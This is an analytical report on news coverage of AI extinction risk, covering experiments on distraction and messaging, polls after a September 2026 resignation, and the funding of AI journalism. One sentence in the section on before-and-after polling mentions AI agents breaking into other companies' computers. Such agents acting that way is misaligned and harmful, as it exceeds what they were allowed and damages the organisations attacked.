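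For forecasts, the participants could borrow Schwitzer's method and agree on a list of what a good story includes. It might include whether the reporter gave the details that any p(doom) needs, such as the event and the date, and whether the forecaster had a financial interest. Reviewers should answer plain questions like these consistently. When Arendt and colleagues' coders recorded whether an article named the method of a suicide, their agreement was 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It fell to 0.74 when they judged whether an article told a story of recovery. If a safety researcher and a sceptic marked the same AI stories and regularly disagreed, the organisers would know that their criteria were too vague.

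Supplying usable material on deadline should be easier, and science media centres already do it for some AI stories. A joint team could also prepare background in advance, such as a short explanation of what AI researchers said in surveys. But AI material goes out of date faster than climate material. A Climate Matters graphic about warming trends needs only new figures each year, whereas a guide to what AI agents can do might have become misleading within months in 2026. Weathercasters also have a regular slot on air, and few newsrooms have one for AI.

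Long-term repetition would be harder to arrange for AI risk because attention to it comes in waves, such as the one after Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026. A project that started during a wave could lose its newsrooms when the wave passed. Climate Matters took nine years to reach 3,535 broadcasts a year, and even then its measurable effect on the public was slight. An AI project that ran for a few months would probably have no effect that a survey could detect.

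The Pulitzer Center's teams of journalists and outside experts meet some of these conditions, because each team's members share a goal and can agree on what the evidence shows. But the teams aren't designed for breaking news and have only six months. The Center's network in Africa, Latin America and Asia may last longer, but it focuses on present harms, so its members don't have to resolve the dispute about extinction risk.

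A project that brought together the Center for AI Safety and Gebru's institute would have to deal with that dispute. CrossCheck's experience suggests that rivals cooperate more readily when an event gives them a common deadline. That event could be an election or a vote on a bill to pause AI development, such as the one Bernie Sanders was drafting in September 2026.

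## Does better coverage change what the public understands?

Public understanding is what people correctly know about the claims, the evidence and the disagreement about AI risk. Evan Hubinger has estimated that AI has more than a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone within a decade. A careful article about his estimate might improve understanding by teaching readers that the number was his own judgement and that many researchers put the risk far lower. It might also make readers more worried, or more willing to support a pause in AI development. These reactions may be sensible, but they don't show that readers understand more.

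Experiments show that a few minutes of reading can change how dangerous people think AI is. Researchers have rarely tested whether readers know more afterwards. Polls give only weak signs that the coverage in September 2026 changed Americans' opinions.

### Knowledge, worry and policy preference

A study can test whether people know that the median AI researcher surveyed in 2023 put the chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe at 5 per cent. But it can't score people's own estimates of that chance as right or wrong, because experts disagree. If an article raises a reader's estimate from 5 to 20 per cent, that doesn't show that the reader has learned anything.

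Most researchers who study the effects of AI coverage ask people for estimates like these or ask which policies they want, partly because there is no agreed test of what people know about AI. CNTI's *AI Literacy & Communication*, a review by a group of journalists and researchers, concludes that the public knows little about AI and that educators haven't settled what "AI literacy" should include. The group lists the effect of current reporting on AI literacy as an open question and says a validated test would make it easier to tell which kinds of reporting work. Koehler's experiment on false balance did test knowledge, but only of what film critics and economists thought.

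Worry is also an imperfect guide to policy preference, because readers can support regulation without being frightened. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 83 per cent of Americans who expect AI to have a very negative impact think the government has done too little about it, as do 43 per cent of those who expect a very positive impact.

People who are frightened of AI may still care more about other issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Twenty-seven per cent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. Twenty-five per cent thought extinction likely and did not name AI. This means that only about one in fourteen of those who thought extinction likely named AI, hardly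 more than the share among all voters.

### Do warnings of extinction distract people from present harm?

Many critics of the extinction debate say it draws attention away from harm that AI already does. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, made this complaint and urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". For years, both sides argued the point with very little evidence.

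*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on whether warnings of extinction make people less concerned about present harm. The experiments took place in 2024 and included 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Hoes and Gilardi recruited everyone through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology.

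The researchers assigned participants to four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers took the headlines from real news stories and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results.

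Participants then rated the danger. In February, Hoes and Gilardi asked them how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various problems. They later realised that answers to this "capability" question might reflect both how likely a problem was and how bad it would be. So in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be, and in June they asked all three questions.

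Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. The distraction claim also requires the same headlines to lower ratings of present harms. The table gives the change in those ratings among people who read about extinction. The last column adjusts for the large number of hypotheses the researchers tested.

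| Rating of present harms | Scale | Month | Change | Could be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1–5 | February | +0.18 | No |
| Capability | 1–5 | June | +0.12 | Yes |
| Capability | 1–10 | June | +0.14 | Yes |
| Likelihood | 1–10 | May | +0.36 | Yes |
| Likelihood | 1–10 | June | +0.07 | Yes |
| Impact | 1–10 | May | −0.42 | Borderline |
| Impact | 1–10 | June | +0.11 | Yes |

Six of the seven changes are increases, including the only one that is clearly more than chance. The exception is a fall of 0.42 in how significant people thought the impact of present harms would be. It only just missed the usual threshold after the correction, so it shouldn't be ignored, but it didn't recur in the larger June experiment. The article's title is therefore a little firmer than its results. Hoes and Gilardi found good evidence against a large distraction effect, and write more cautiously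 in the text that they found no consistent evidence of one.

Participants also thought present harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read. This is unsurprising, since some present harms have already happened. It is stranger that participants in June rated the impact of the two about equally, since anyone who took the question literally would surely think the end of humanity worse than biased software. Perhaps people used the top of the scale for anything serious, or hadn't thought the question through.

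The experiments also don't show what happens to someone who reads about extinction every day for three weeks, as many people could have done in September 2026, because each participant read five headlines once and answered immediately. The researchers measured participants' estimates of danger but didn't test whether they knew more. Hoes told the University of Zurich's press office, in *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones. That qualification is right, because the damage critics fear could also happen in newsrooms and parliaments.

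### News space, politicians and money

Because editors have limited space and politicians have limited time, extinction could crowd out discrimination on a front page or in a committee even if readers still cared just as much about discrimination. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI systems as human, makes this point about the Zurich experiments, which it says weigh against distraction in individuals but leave open its effect on funding, regulation and institutions' agendas. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

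*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, breaks the distraction argument into steps. In one version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. Each step needs evidence, and the paper suggests a simpler explanation for the first, in which ChatGPT's success attracted the investment and the investment then made people worry about extinction.

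The evidence doesn't suggest that coverage of extinction risk has taken much news space from AI's present harms. Allaham and colleagues found that few of the articles about AI's harms in 2022–24 mentioned existential risk. But nobody knows how many more articles about present harms newspapers would have published without the extinction debate. Nobody seems to have counted whether such stories became scarcer in September 2026, when extinction was most prominent.

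Governments' actions give mixed evidence on whether attention to catastrophic risk distracts from present harms. President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, five months after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. The order covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks. At Britain's Bletchley Park summit the following month, three of the four roundtables about risk concerned catastrophic dangers, and one concerned harm to democracy and rights. The British government said that other international and national bodies were already dealing with present harms. Whether the summit's focus was a reasonable division of labour or a distraction depends on whether those bodies do that work.

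Groups concerned with present harms didn't immediately lose funding. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and $1.1 million over two years to Timnit Gebru's institute. Both grants were larger than its previous grants to the same groups. Foundations may take months to decide on a grant, though, so these two are weak evidence about the longer term.

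Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising AI hype, used to accept the distraction argument but has since said he was wrong. He thinks safety campaigners and ethics campaigners have often helped each other in policy debates, despite their reluctance to work together.

Polling in 2026 also suggests that people can worry about more than one thing at once. In an Associated Press poll, about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. CBS News (2026) reported in May that most Americans expected AI to take jobs. Its poll in mid-September, a week after Jacob Coxon's thread, found that concern about jobs was still widespread.

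### Messages that mobilise

Some safety campaigners now think talking about extinction is ineffective. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists that promotes AI safety. They believe that AI could cause human extinction and want enough public pressure to make governments act.

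They offer three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. Each idea is supported mostly by research into other subjects, such as conversations about cancer care, so Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages about AI directly.

An online survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling. This method, known as maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose between messages, whereas a rating scale lets them rate every message as compelling.

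Messages about jobs did best on average. Messages about children came second and had the most consistent scores. Existential risk came last and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth out of six.

Three messages are a small sample of what a campaigner could say on a theme. The mental health theme scored badly largely because of one message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average was zero, so people picked its messages as best about as often as worst. A better-written message about extinction might have changed that theme's score too. The method also compares messages only with one another, so a message that comes last may still persuade people. The researchers asked what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but didn't observe whether anyone did.

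Trippenbach and colleagues' other evidence is more indirect. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Sixty per cent were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57 per cent about its effect on jobs, but people ranked AI itself below problems such as war and climate change. Trippenbach and colleagues also found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the 2023 statement and the Bletchley Park summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots.

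Campaigners disagree about whether worry over losing control of AI has been falling. Trippenbach and colleagues write that it has held steady at around 60 per cent in various polls. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a Seismic Foundation finding that it fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. Different poll questions could explain the gap, but reporters shouldn't present either result as the trend.

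The research also predates September 2026, when Coxon's warning drew far more attention than the 2025 data suggested it would. Even so, the finding that extinction doesn't mobilise people fits the June 2026 poll, in which most voters who expected extinction ranked other issues higher. Some campaigners instead attribute public indifference to a lack of awareness. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that safety groups were turning to social media creators because of what Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI called a "massive awareness gap".

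Trippenbach and colleagues openly want to mobilise people, and this leads them to give advice that would worsen public understanding. They explain that vivid stories make people think an event is more common than it is, and recommend vivid stories of present harm for that purpose, "regardless of how common they may be". A parent who read many such stories might demand regulation but also greatly overestimate how often chatbots are involved in suicides. This is distortion by the definitions used for AI coverage, even if every story is true.

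The Seismic Foundation's researchers sorted the public into 20 groups and looked for people who were both concerned about AI and likely to take political action, whereas a teacher would start with the people who know least. One of the two groups they recommend, "Tech-Positive Urbanites", is highly educated and already follows the news closely.

### What people take from an article or an evening's talk

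Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested longer texts in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They examined writing about software as if it were a person, a fault that Nirit Weiss-Blatt and many others complain about. Between January and May 2026 they paid Americans to read seven or eight pages of explanatory articles about either chatbots or the systems that recommend films and products. Half read versions with human-like wording, such as that nobody understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", while the others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

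The wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues compared 13 measures of opinion, such as who should take the blame when AI causes harm and whether people might lose control of it. Across both technologies, the data favoured no effect on 12 and were inconclusive on the other. Writing that software "wants" things may be inaccurate, which is still a reason for editors to avoid it. But this experiment gives them no reason to expect that changing the vocabulary will quickly change readers' views.

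The articles' content had a clearer effect. A fifth group of 97 people read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they thought AI's effect on society was less positive and had less confidence in safety testing. The results were inconclusive on whether the excerpts changed their views about humans losing control of AI, the subject such articles would be most expected to affect.

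Hou and colleagues report these results as Bayes factors, which measure how strongly the data favour a change over no change. The factor for society was about 147,000, which is overwhelming evidence of some change but doesn't measure its size. The result for safety testing is less certain. Participants answered different questions on that subject before and after reading, and everyone answered them in the same order, so the later questions themselves may have prompted gloomier answers.

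The researchers did test participants' knowledge with a short comprehension test after each article, but they used it to exclude anyone with fewer than seven correct answers out of nine. About nine in ten passed. Giving the same people the test again a month later would have shown what they remembered and let the researchers compare the two wordings on accuracy as well as opinion.

A public talk gives people more time to think. In March 2026, Nate Soares, who argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. He then answered questions for about 50 minutes, first from the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and then from the audience. Soares and Kestin report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that the average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent among the 89 people who answered surveys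 both before and after.

People who had heard little about the subject raised their estimates most, by 12 points on average, and none of them lowered theirs. Those who had heard a great deal raised theirs by 3 points. Two of the ten who called themselves experts lowered their estimates, and the other eight didn't change theirs. The audience had chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, there was no comparison group, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. We can therefore infer little about the public from the size of the change.

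The change in confidence is more revealing. The share of people who were very or completely confident in their estimate rose from 17 to 28 per cent, and newcomers gained the most confidence. Soares and Kestin take this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. But experts on this question disagree enormously, and somebody who had just learned that might well become less confident. The hour may have persuaded newcomers without informing them, since they grew surer of a number that nobody can check.

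Smaller message tests share this weakness. Noah Wilson ran a pilot in which people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79 per cent said they were more concerned, and 80 per cent said they were more supportive of federal regulation. People are poor judges of how much their own views have changed, and participants could easily guess what answer he hoped for. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a forum post about another message test, recommends vivid stories about individual people but takes no position on whether raising concern is good.

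The Zurich, New York and Harvard researchers questioned people immediately after they read or listened, so nobody knows whether the effects lasted a week. None gave people a distorted story and then a correction, which would be the most direct test of what better coverage does. The Harvard evening also differed from citizens' deliberation, in which organisers usually choose participants by lottery, brief them with material from several sides and give them time to question opposing experts. Participants in such a meeting about extinction risk might better understand why experts disagree, even if their average estimate of the risk didn't change.

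### Did September 2026 change opinion?

The coverage that followed Coxon's resignation gave the public far more exposure than any experiment could. Several pollsters questioned Americans in the weeks after his thread of 8 September, and some results look dramatic. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reported that 73 per cent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

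A single poll can't show a change, however, and Quinnipiac doesn't appear to have asked about survival before. The table compares Quinnipiac's results, and one from AP-NORC (a partnership between the AP and a research organisation at the University of Chicago), with the nearest earlier figures.

| What Americans said | Before the thread | After it | Same question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) | Yes |
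| AI is moving too fast | 63% (February 2026), 71% (May 2026) | 64% (October 2026) | No |
| They are concerned about a threat to humanity's survival | 41% (March 2026) | 73% (September 2026) | No |

The question about daily life is the only one that the same pollster repeated in the same words. HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* reported that the share expecting more harm than good rose by 11 points in the year before the September coverage. The share then fell by two points, which could easily be chance. (Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) described the earlier rise as 11 per cent, but a rise from 44 to 55 is an increase of 25 per cent.) Three weeks of stories about extinction therefore coincided with no visible change in how Americans expected AI to affect their own lives.

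Opinion about the pace of AI looks equally stable. The AP-NORC poll in October, described in Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), found that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent at about the right pace and 8 per cent too slowly. The nearest earlier figure is 63 per cent, in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), but Pew offered a "not sure" option, which 16 per cent chose. YouGov (2026) found a higher figure, 71 per cent, in early May.

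An average can stay the same when opposing changes cancel out. In YouGov's poll at the end of May, 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's October poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans did. The pollsters worded the question differently, so the gap may not have widened. But by October President Trump had called the warnings a "hoax", and some of his supporters may have become less worried while his opponents became more so.

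The apparent jump in fear for humanity's survival, from 41 to 73 per cent, is between polls that asked very different questions. In March, YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* asked about "a technology" causing the end of the human race. In September, Quinnipiac asked whether future AI systems "could potentially" threaten human survival. People more readily say yes to a potential threat than to the end of the human race. Some of the increase may be real, but nobody can tell how much.

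The wording mattered just as much within a few weeks of the thread. A Politico poll of 2,064 adults, taken from 13 to 15 September, produced the headline figure that 63 per cent of Americans think AI could destroy humanity. That figure combines the 26 per cent who saw a moderate risk, the 20 per cent who saw a significant one and the 17 per cent who thought AI would almost certainly do it, according to Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). Without the moderate group, it is 37 per cent, close to the 33 per cent who saw a "high risk" of extinction in an October poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post*, described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

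In the October poll, taken after weeks of warnings about extinction, Americans rated extinction the lowest of five risks. Seventy-three per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers, and 65 per cent saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent about AI agents doing harm on their own.

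Support for stopping AI development varied even more with the wording. Politico found that 48 per cent wanted a pause on more advanced models. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30 per cent chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent chose to slow down. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), very few people wanted to stop AI completely. A campaigner or a company could accurately quote whichever result suited them.

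Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys for Our World in Data. He found that wording changed the size of the groups. When pollsters offer a middle answer, many people take it, and the positive share shrinks. In Pew's survey, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI, 37 per cent were equally concerned and excited, and only 9 per cent were more excited. But negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys. These results are strong evidence of how Americans feel about AI, but they don't show what Americans know about it.

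YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) did report a rapid rise in concern. In its poll of 18 to 21 September, 53 per cent of Democrats, 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. This could be right without contradicting Quinnipiac, because a person may decide that AI is more dangerous to the world and still expect the same effect on their own daily life.

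### Why a before-and-after difference is not enough

Even if every poll had shown a jump in September, the coverage would have been only one possible cause. American politicians were arguing about data centres and preparing for the midterm elections. AI agents had broken into other companies' computers that summer, and people may have reacted to the incidents themselves rather than to the way journalists described them. People who feared for their jobs in August still had reason to in September. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who took part in the AP-NORC poll, mentioned *The Terminator* when talking about AI, but his main worry was self-driving trucks.

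People also form opinions by using AI. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of Americans who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51 per cent in April 2025 to 38 per cent that November. Over much the same period, Quinnipiac recorded its 11-point rise in the share expecting more harm than good. Familiarity might have made people warier, or the two changes might be unrelated.

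Some trends were also under way long before September. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that 63 per cent of registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, up 7 points in two years. If worry was already rising at that rate, a poll taken after any burst of coverage would probably show more worry than one taken a year earlier.

The longest survey series shows how hard it is to separate these causes. According to Pew Research Center (2026), the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI was 37 per cent in November 2021 and 38 per cent in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT came out. By August 2023 it was 52 per cent. In those eight months people read a great deal about AI, including the open letter calling for a pause and the statement on extinction, but millions also tried ChatGPT. The figure then stayed between 50 and 52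 per cent up to the latest survey in June 2026, while coverage remained heavy. Coverage may have raised concern in 2023 and had little effect since, or it may never have had much effect.

A flat line also doesn't prove that coverage had no effect. Most people who are inclined to worry about AI may already have been worried, leaving few for Coxon to alarm. Reassuring stories may also have offset frightening ones. To separate these possibilities, a researcher would need to interview the same people before and after a burst of coverage and find out what each had read. Even then, people who follow AI news would differ in other ways from people who don't.

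Such a design would reveal an effect on understanding only if the interviewers asked questions with right answers, for example whether Hubinger's figure was a company forecast or a personal estimate, what period it covered, and whether most researchers gave a figure as high. The September polls measured in detail how afraid Americans were, but their published results don't show how many people could have answered questions like these.

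## Who can pay for better coverage without influencing it?

Most projects to improve AI coverage depend on grants. Newsrooms have cut their own training and many of their specialist reporters, so outsiders pay for the Pulitzer Center's courses and the Tarbell fellows' salaries. These funders can influence journalism in three ways. They can choose the topic, for example by offering money for stories about lost jobs but not for stories about extinction. They can choose the people, by paying one reporter's salary and turning another down. They can also control the text, by reading drafts and asking for changes.

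The usual protection is an editorial firewall, a rule that keeps funders from ordering, seeing or changing the stories they pay for. But the rule applies only after a funder has decided which subjects to support and whoever hands out the money has decided which reporters get it.

### The Tarbell Center and OpenAI

Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, part of a database of public grant records, lists about $26 million in gifts to the Center since 2022. Coefficient Giving, a foundation called Open Philanthropy until 2025, gave 89 per cent of that. It manages the giving of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic who gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, gave 8 per cent. The Future of Life Institute, a group that warns about AI risk, gave $150,000, or 1 per cent.

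In October 2025 the Center's fellow at NBC News reported that at least seven non-profits critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas in the company's legal battle with Elon Musk, and that the groups thought OpenAI was trying to intimidate them (*OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits*, NBC News, 2025). One group in the story was the Future of Life Institute. The news site Semafor reported that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter (Tani, *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, 2025). NBC then quietly added a disclosure to the article.

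OpenAI had a fair point about disclosure, because readers deserved to know that one of the groups accusing the company had helped to fund the programme that paid the reporter. But the payment didn't make the story wrong, and Cillian Crosson, the Center's executive director, accused OpenAI of attacking the reporting without addressing its facts. The Institute had also given only about 2 per cent of the funding, even before Coefficient Giving made its largest grant in February 2026. Even a small gift creates a conflict of interest when the donor appears in the story, but Coefficient Giving's money is more likely to affect which stories the fellows write.

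The conservative Washington Examiner published *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* at about the same time. The newspaper reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and reported that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics and that many of their angles were popular with effective altruists. It gave no counts and didn't compare the fellows with other technology reporters. Its examples also included bigoted AI models and the energy used by data centres, which worry many people who think the extinction debate is a distraction.

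The Examiner's article makes a stronger point about which journalists keep their jobs. NBC announced major layoffs in October 2025, a month after it took on a fellow whose salary the Center paid. If a newsroom is shrinking and its AI reporters are free, donors can get more coverage of AI without asking for it.

Tani credited the fellows with newsworthy scoops, some of them critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI, but advised editors to think carefully before accepting reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view. Semafor had briefly taken a fellow but ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work. A specialist in non-profit media ethics declined to give Tani an opinion because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

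The Center kept growing despite the criticism. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reported in October that the Center would spend $10 million on newsrooms by the end of 2027. It had given out only about $400,000 in grants over the previous four years, according to *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The first $480,000 went to *Machine Gods*, a video podcast that Kevin Roose and Casey Newton make with the broadcaster NPR, and $250,000 went to NPR's team covering power and influence.

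### What the firewall leaves open

Crosson describes two firewalls, one between the donors and the Center and another between the Center and the newsrooms. Nobody has produced evidence that either has failed. People at Bloomberg, NBC and Vox Media told Tani that fellows work under the newsroom's own editors. The protection is weaker at Transformer, which the Center runs itself, because there is no outside newsroom between the Center and the articles. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* promises independence from funders and names Coefficient Giving as the main one.

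Neither firewall covers the choice of topic. *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) lists the new fund's priorities, including the conduct of leading AI companies, lobbying, AI policy, incidents, China and jobs. Discrimination and environmental damage aren't on the list, although a newsroom might fit them under another heading. The Center leaves every editorial decision to the recipient, but a newsroom that wants the money has good reason to propose something on the list.

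Such grants are common in non-profit journalism. The Examination's *Policies*, which follow the standards of the American trade body for non-profit news, let donors support coverage of a particular topic but not review stories. Washington Free Beacon's *Anti-Nuke Charity Pays for CNN Reporter on Nuke Beat*, a hostile account from a conservative outlet, describes a similar arrangement outside AI. The Outrider Foundation, which opposes nuclear weapons, supports a CNN reporter who covers nuclear threats, and had a similar deal with him when he was at *USA Today*. CNN keeps full control of the text, but the foundation helped to decide that CNN would have this beat and that this reporter would cover it.

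Scott, Bunce and Wright (2019), in *Foundation Funding and the Boundaries of Journalism*, interviewed foundation staff and journalists about non-profit international news. They found that foundations didn't try to influence stories directly, but their money encouraged longer, "impact"-driven stories on particular themes outside the daily news agenda. Interviews can't show what the same journalists would have covered without the grants. But the finding fits the Tarbell case, where critics can point to the Center's priorities and hiring but not to changes to the text of a story.

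The evidence about how fellows are chosen is more direct. In its call for 2025 fellows, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism described its ideal applicants as "concerned about the potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence". The NBC reporter was in that year's group. For 2026, the Center removed the phrase and asked only that applicants think deeply about what advanced AI would mean. The Washington Examiner reported that the Center's website says it doesn't judge applicants by their ideology, which fits the 2026 call better than the 2025 one.

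Coefficient Giving's stated reason for an early grant of $999,000 to support the fellowship was to help the community of people working on catastrophic risk grow, according to Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good*. The Tarbell Center's fundraising page lists journalists' scepticism about such risks among the reasons newsrooms may fail to cover AI urgently enough. The blogger Stephen Downes concluded that the Center had already exercised its influence by choosing the fellows, regardless of any firewall that came afterwards.

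*Who Paid the Journalists Who Demanded Jensen Huang Resign?*, an article in the partisan newsletter Amuse on X, compares the fellowships to a donor-funded university chair in AI safety. The donor never reads the professor's manuscripts, but the university has a permanent reason to hire someone who thinks AI is dangerous. The comparison is good, but the article's evidence is weaker. Its writer says the Center rejected his grant application and those of every journalist he knows who is neutral or favourable towards AI. He doesn't say how many applied or how good their proposals were, so the rejections may have had nothing to do with their views.

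He also counted seven current fellows who, within four days in November 2026, had bylines or credits on stories about Jensen Huang and the scandal that led him to resign briefly as Nvidia's chief executive. He takes this as a sign of a campaign. But the *New York Times* had broken the story without a Tarbell fellow, and reporters hired to cover AI would presumably cover a crisis at its main chip supplier whoever paid them. A fairer test would compare the fellows' stories with those of other reporters on the same desks.

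A funder's influence over which topics are covered and who covers them can also make coverage more accurate. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher quoted by Manifund, says the Tarbell reporters he has dealt with read the research, ask critical questions and make far fewer factual errors than the average journalist. He isn't a neutral judge, because he works in the field the Center covers and has recommended a $10,000 donation to it. Still, a donor may reduce distortion by paying for coverage of a neglected subject that a newsroom without donors might leave out.

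### Money from AI companies

AI companies support journalism on a larger scale, though they seldom pay for stories about AI risk. In October 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft put $10 million into a programme run by the Lenfest Institute, an American non-profit that supports local news. Half was cash and half was software credits, according to ProPublica, an investigative newsroom that later joined the programme. The total is the same size as the Tarbell Center's new fund.

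Eleven newsrooms were taking part when the Lenfest Institute interviewed Chase Davis about the programme. He said each chose its own projects, from tools that monitor public meetings to advertising and subscriptions. Gazetteer SF's *San Francisco Standard is going ‘AI-native’* reports that the *Standard*, whose main backer is the venture capitalist Michael Moritz, received $150,000 to build an app and other AI features. Such grants don't determine what a reporter writes about AI, but they do make newsrooms users of the donors' products, and managers who depend on a company's software may be less eager to investigate it.

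Licensing deals, in which an AI company pays to use a publisher's articles, involve much larger sums. The Contrarian's opinion article *When the Newsroom Becomes a Server Farm* puts OpenAI's deal with News Corp, which owns the *Wall Street Journal*, at up to $250 million over five years. One year of that could be worth nearly twice what the Tarbell Center has received since 2022. The article puts Axel Springer's deal at roughly $13 million a year and argues that it becomes dangerous for such publishers to criticise their benefactors.

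Publishers see these deals as ordinary sales. Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, told CJR in August 2026 that if OpenAI's payment seems a fair price, "you say yes". In December, Apple announced a partnership with more than 20 news organisations, including the BBC and CNN, to supply its assistant Siri with news, according to Pew Research Center's *How Americans followed the 2026 midterm results*. A buyer of articles has no formal say over topics, reporters or wording, but it can decline to renew the contract, which gives managers a reason to avoid coverage that might upset it. That pressure is hard to detect, because a reporter may never learn why an editor lost interest in a story.

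Publishers can also have the opposite interest. Truthout's *The Entire Journalism Industry Is on a Collision Course With AI* describes a lawsuit in which 60 publishers, with more than 500 outlets between them, accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of using their articles without permission or payment. The *New York Times* has its own suit. These publishers could win damages from companies that their reporters cover. One newsroom can also receive money from both camps. Vox Media has a licensing deal, and its site The Verge has hosted a series of Tarbell fellows.

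Ownership gives the most control, because an owner can use all three channels. Truthdig's *One Year Later* accuses Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, of making the *Washington Post* a cheerleader for billionaires and AI, and reports that he laid off nearly half its newsroom in February 2026. Truthdig is critical of Bezos, and the layoffs don't prove that he wanted gentler stories about AI. But an owner can influence a paper's coverage by deciding who works there, without asking for changes to any story.

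Even the philanthropic money isn't entirely separate from the industry. Amuse on X points out that the Tarbell Center refuses donations from the leading AI companies but accepts them from people who own shares in those companies. Moskovitz, like Tallinn, invested early in Anthropic. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has also committed $150 million to place 1,000 fellows in non-profits, and notes that this money and the shareholders' gifts come from the same handful of companies. If those non-profits later comment on AI in the news, reporters will need to ask about their funding, as they would with a scientist.

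### Which safeguard closes which channel

Several safeguards could supplement a firewall, but most leave at least one channel open.

| Safeguard | Choice of topic | Choice of people | Control of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editorial firewall | Open | Open | Closed |
| Disclosure in each story | Open, but readers can see it | Open, but readers can see it | Open |
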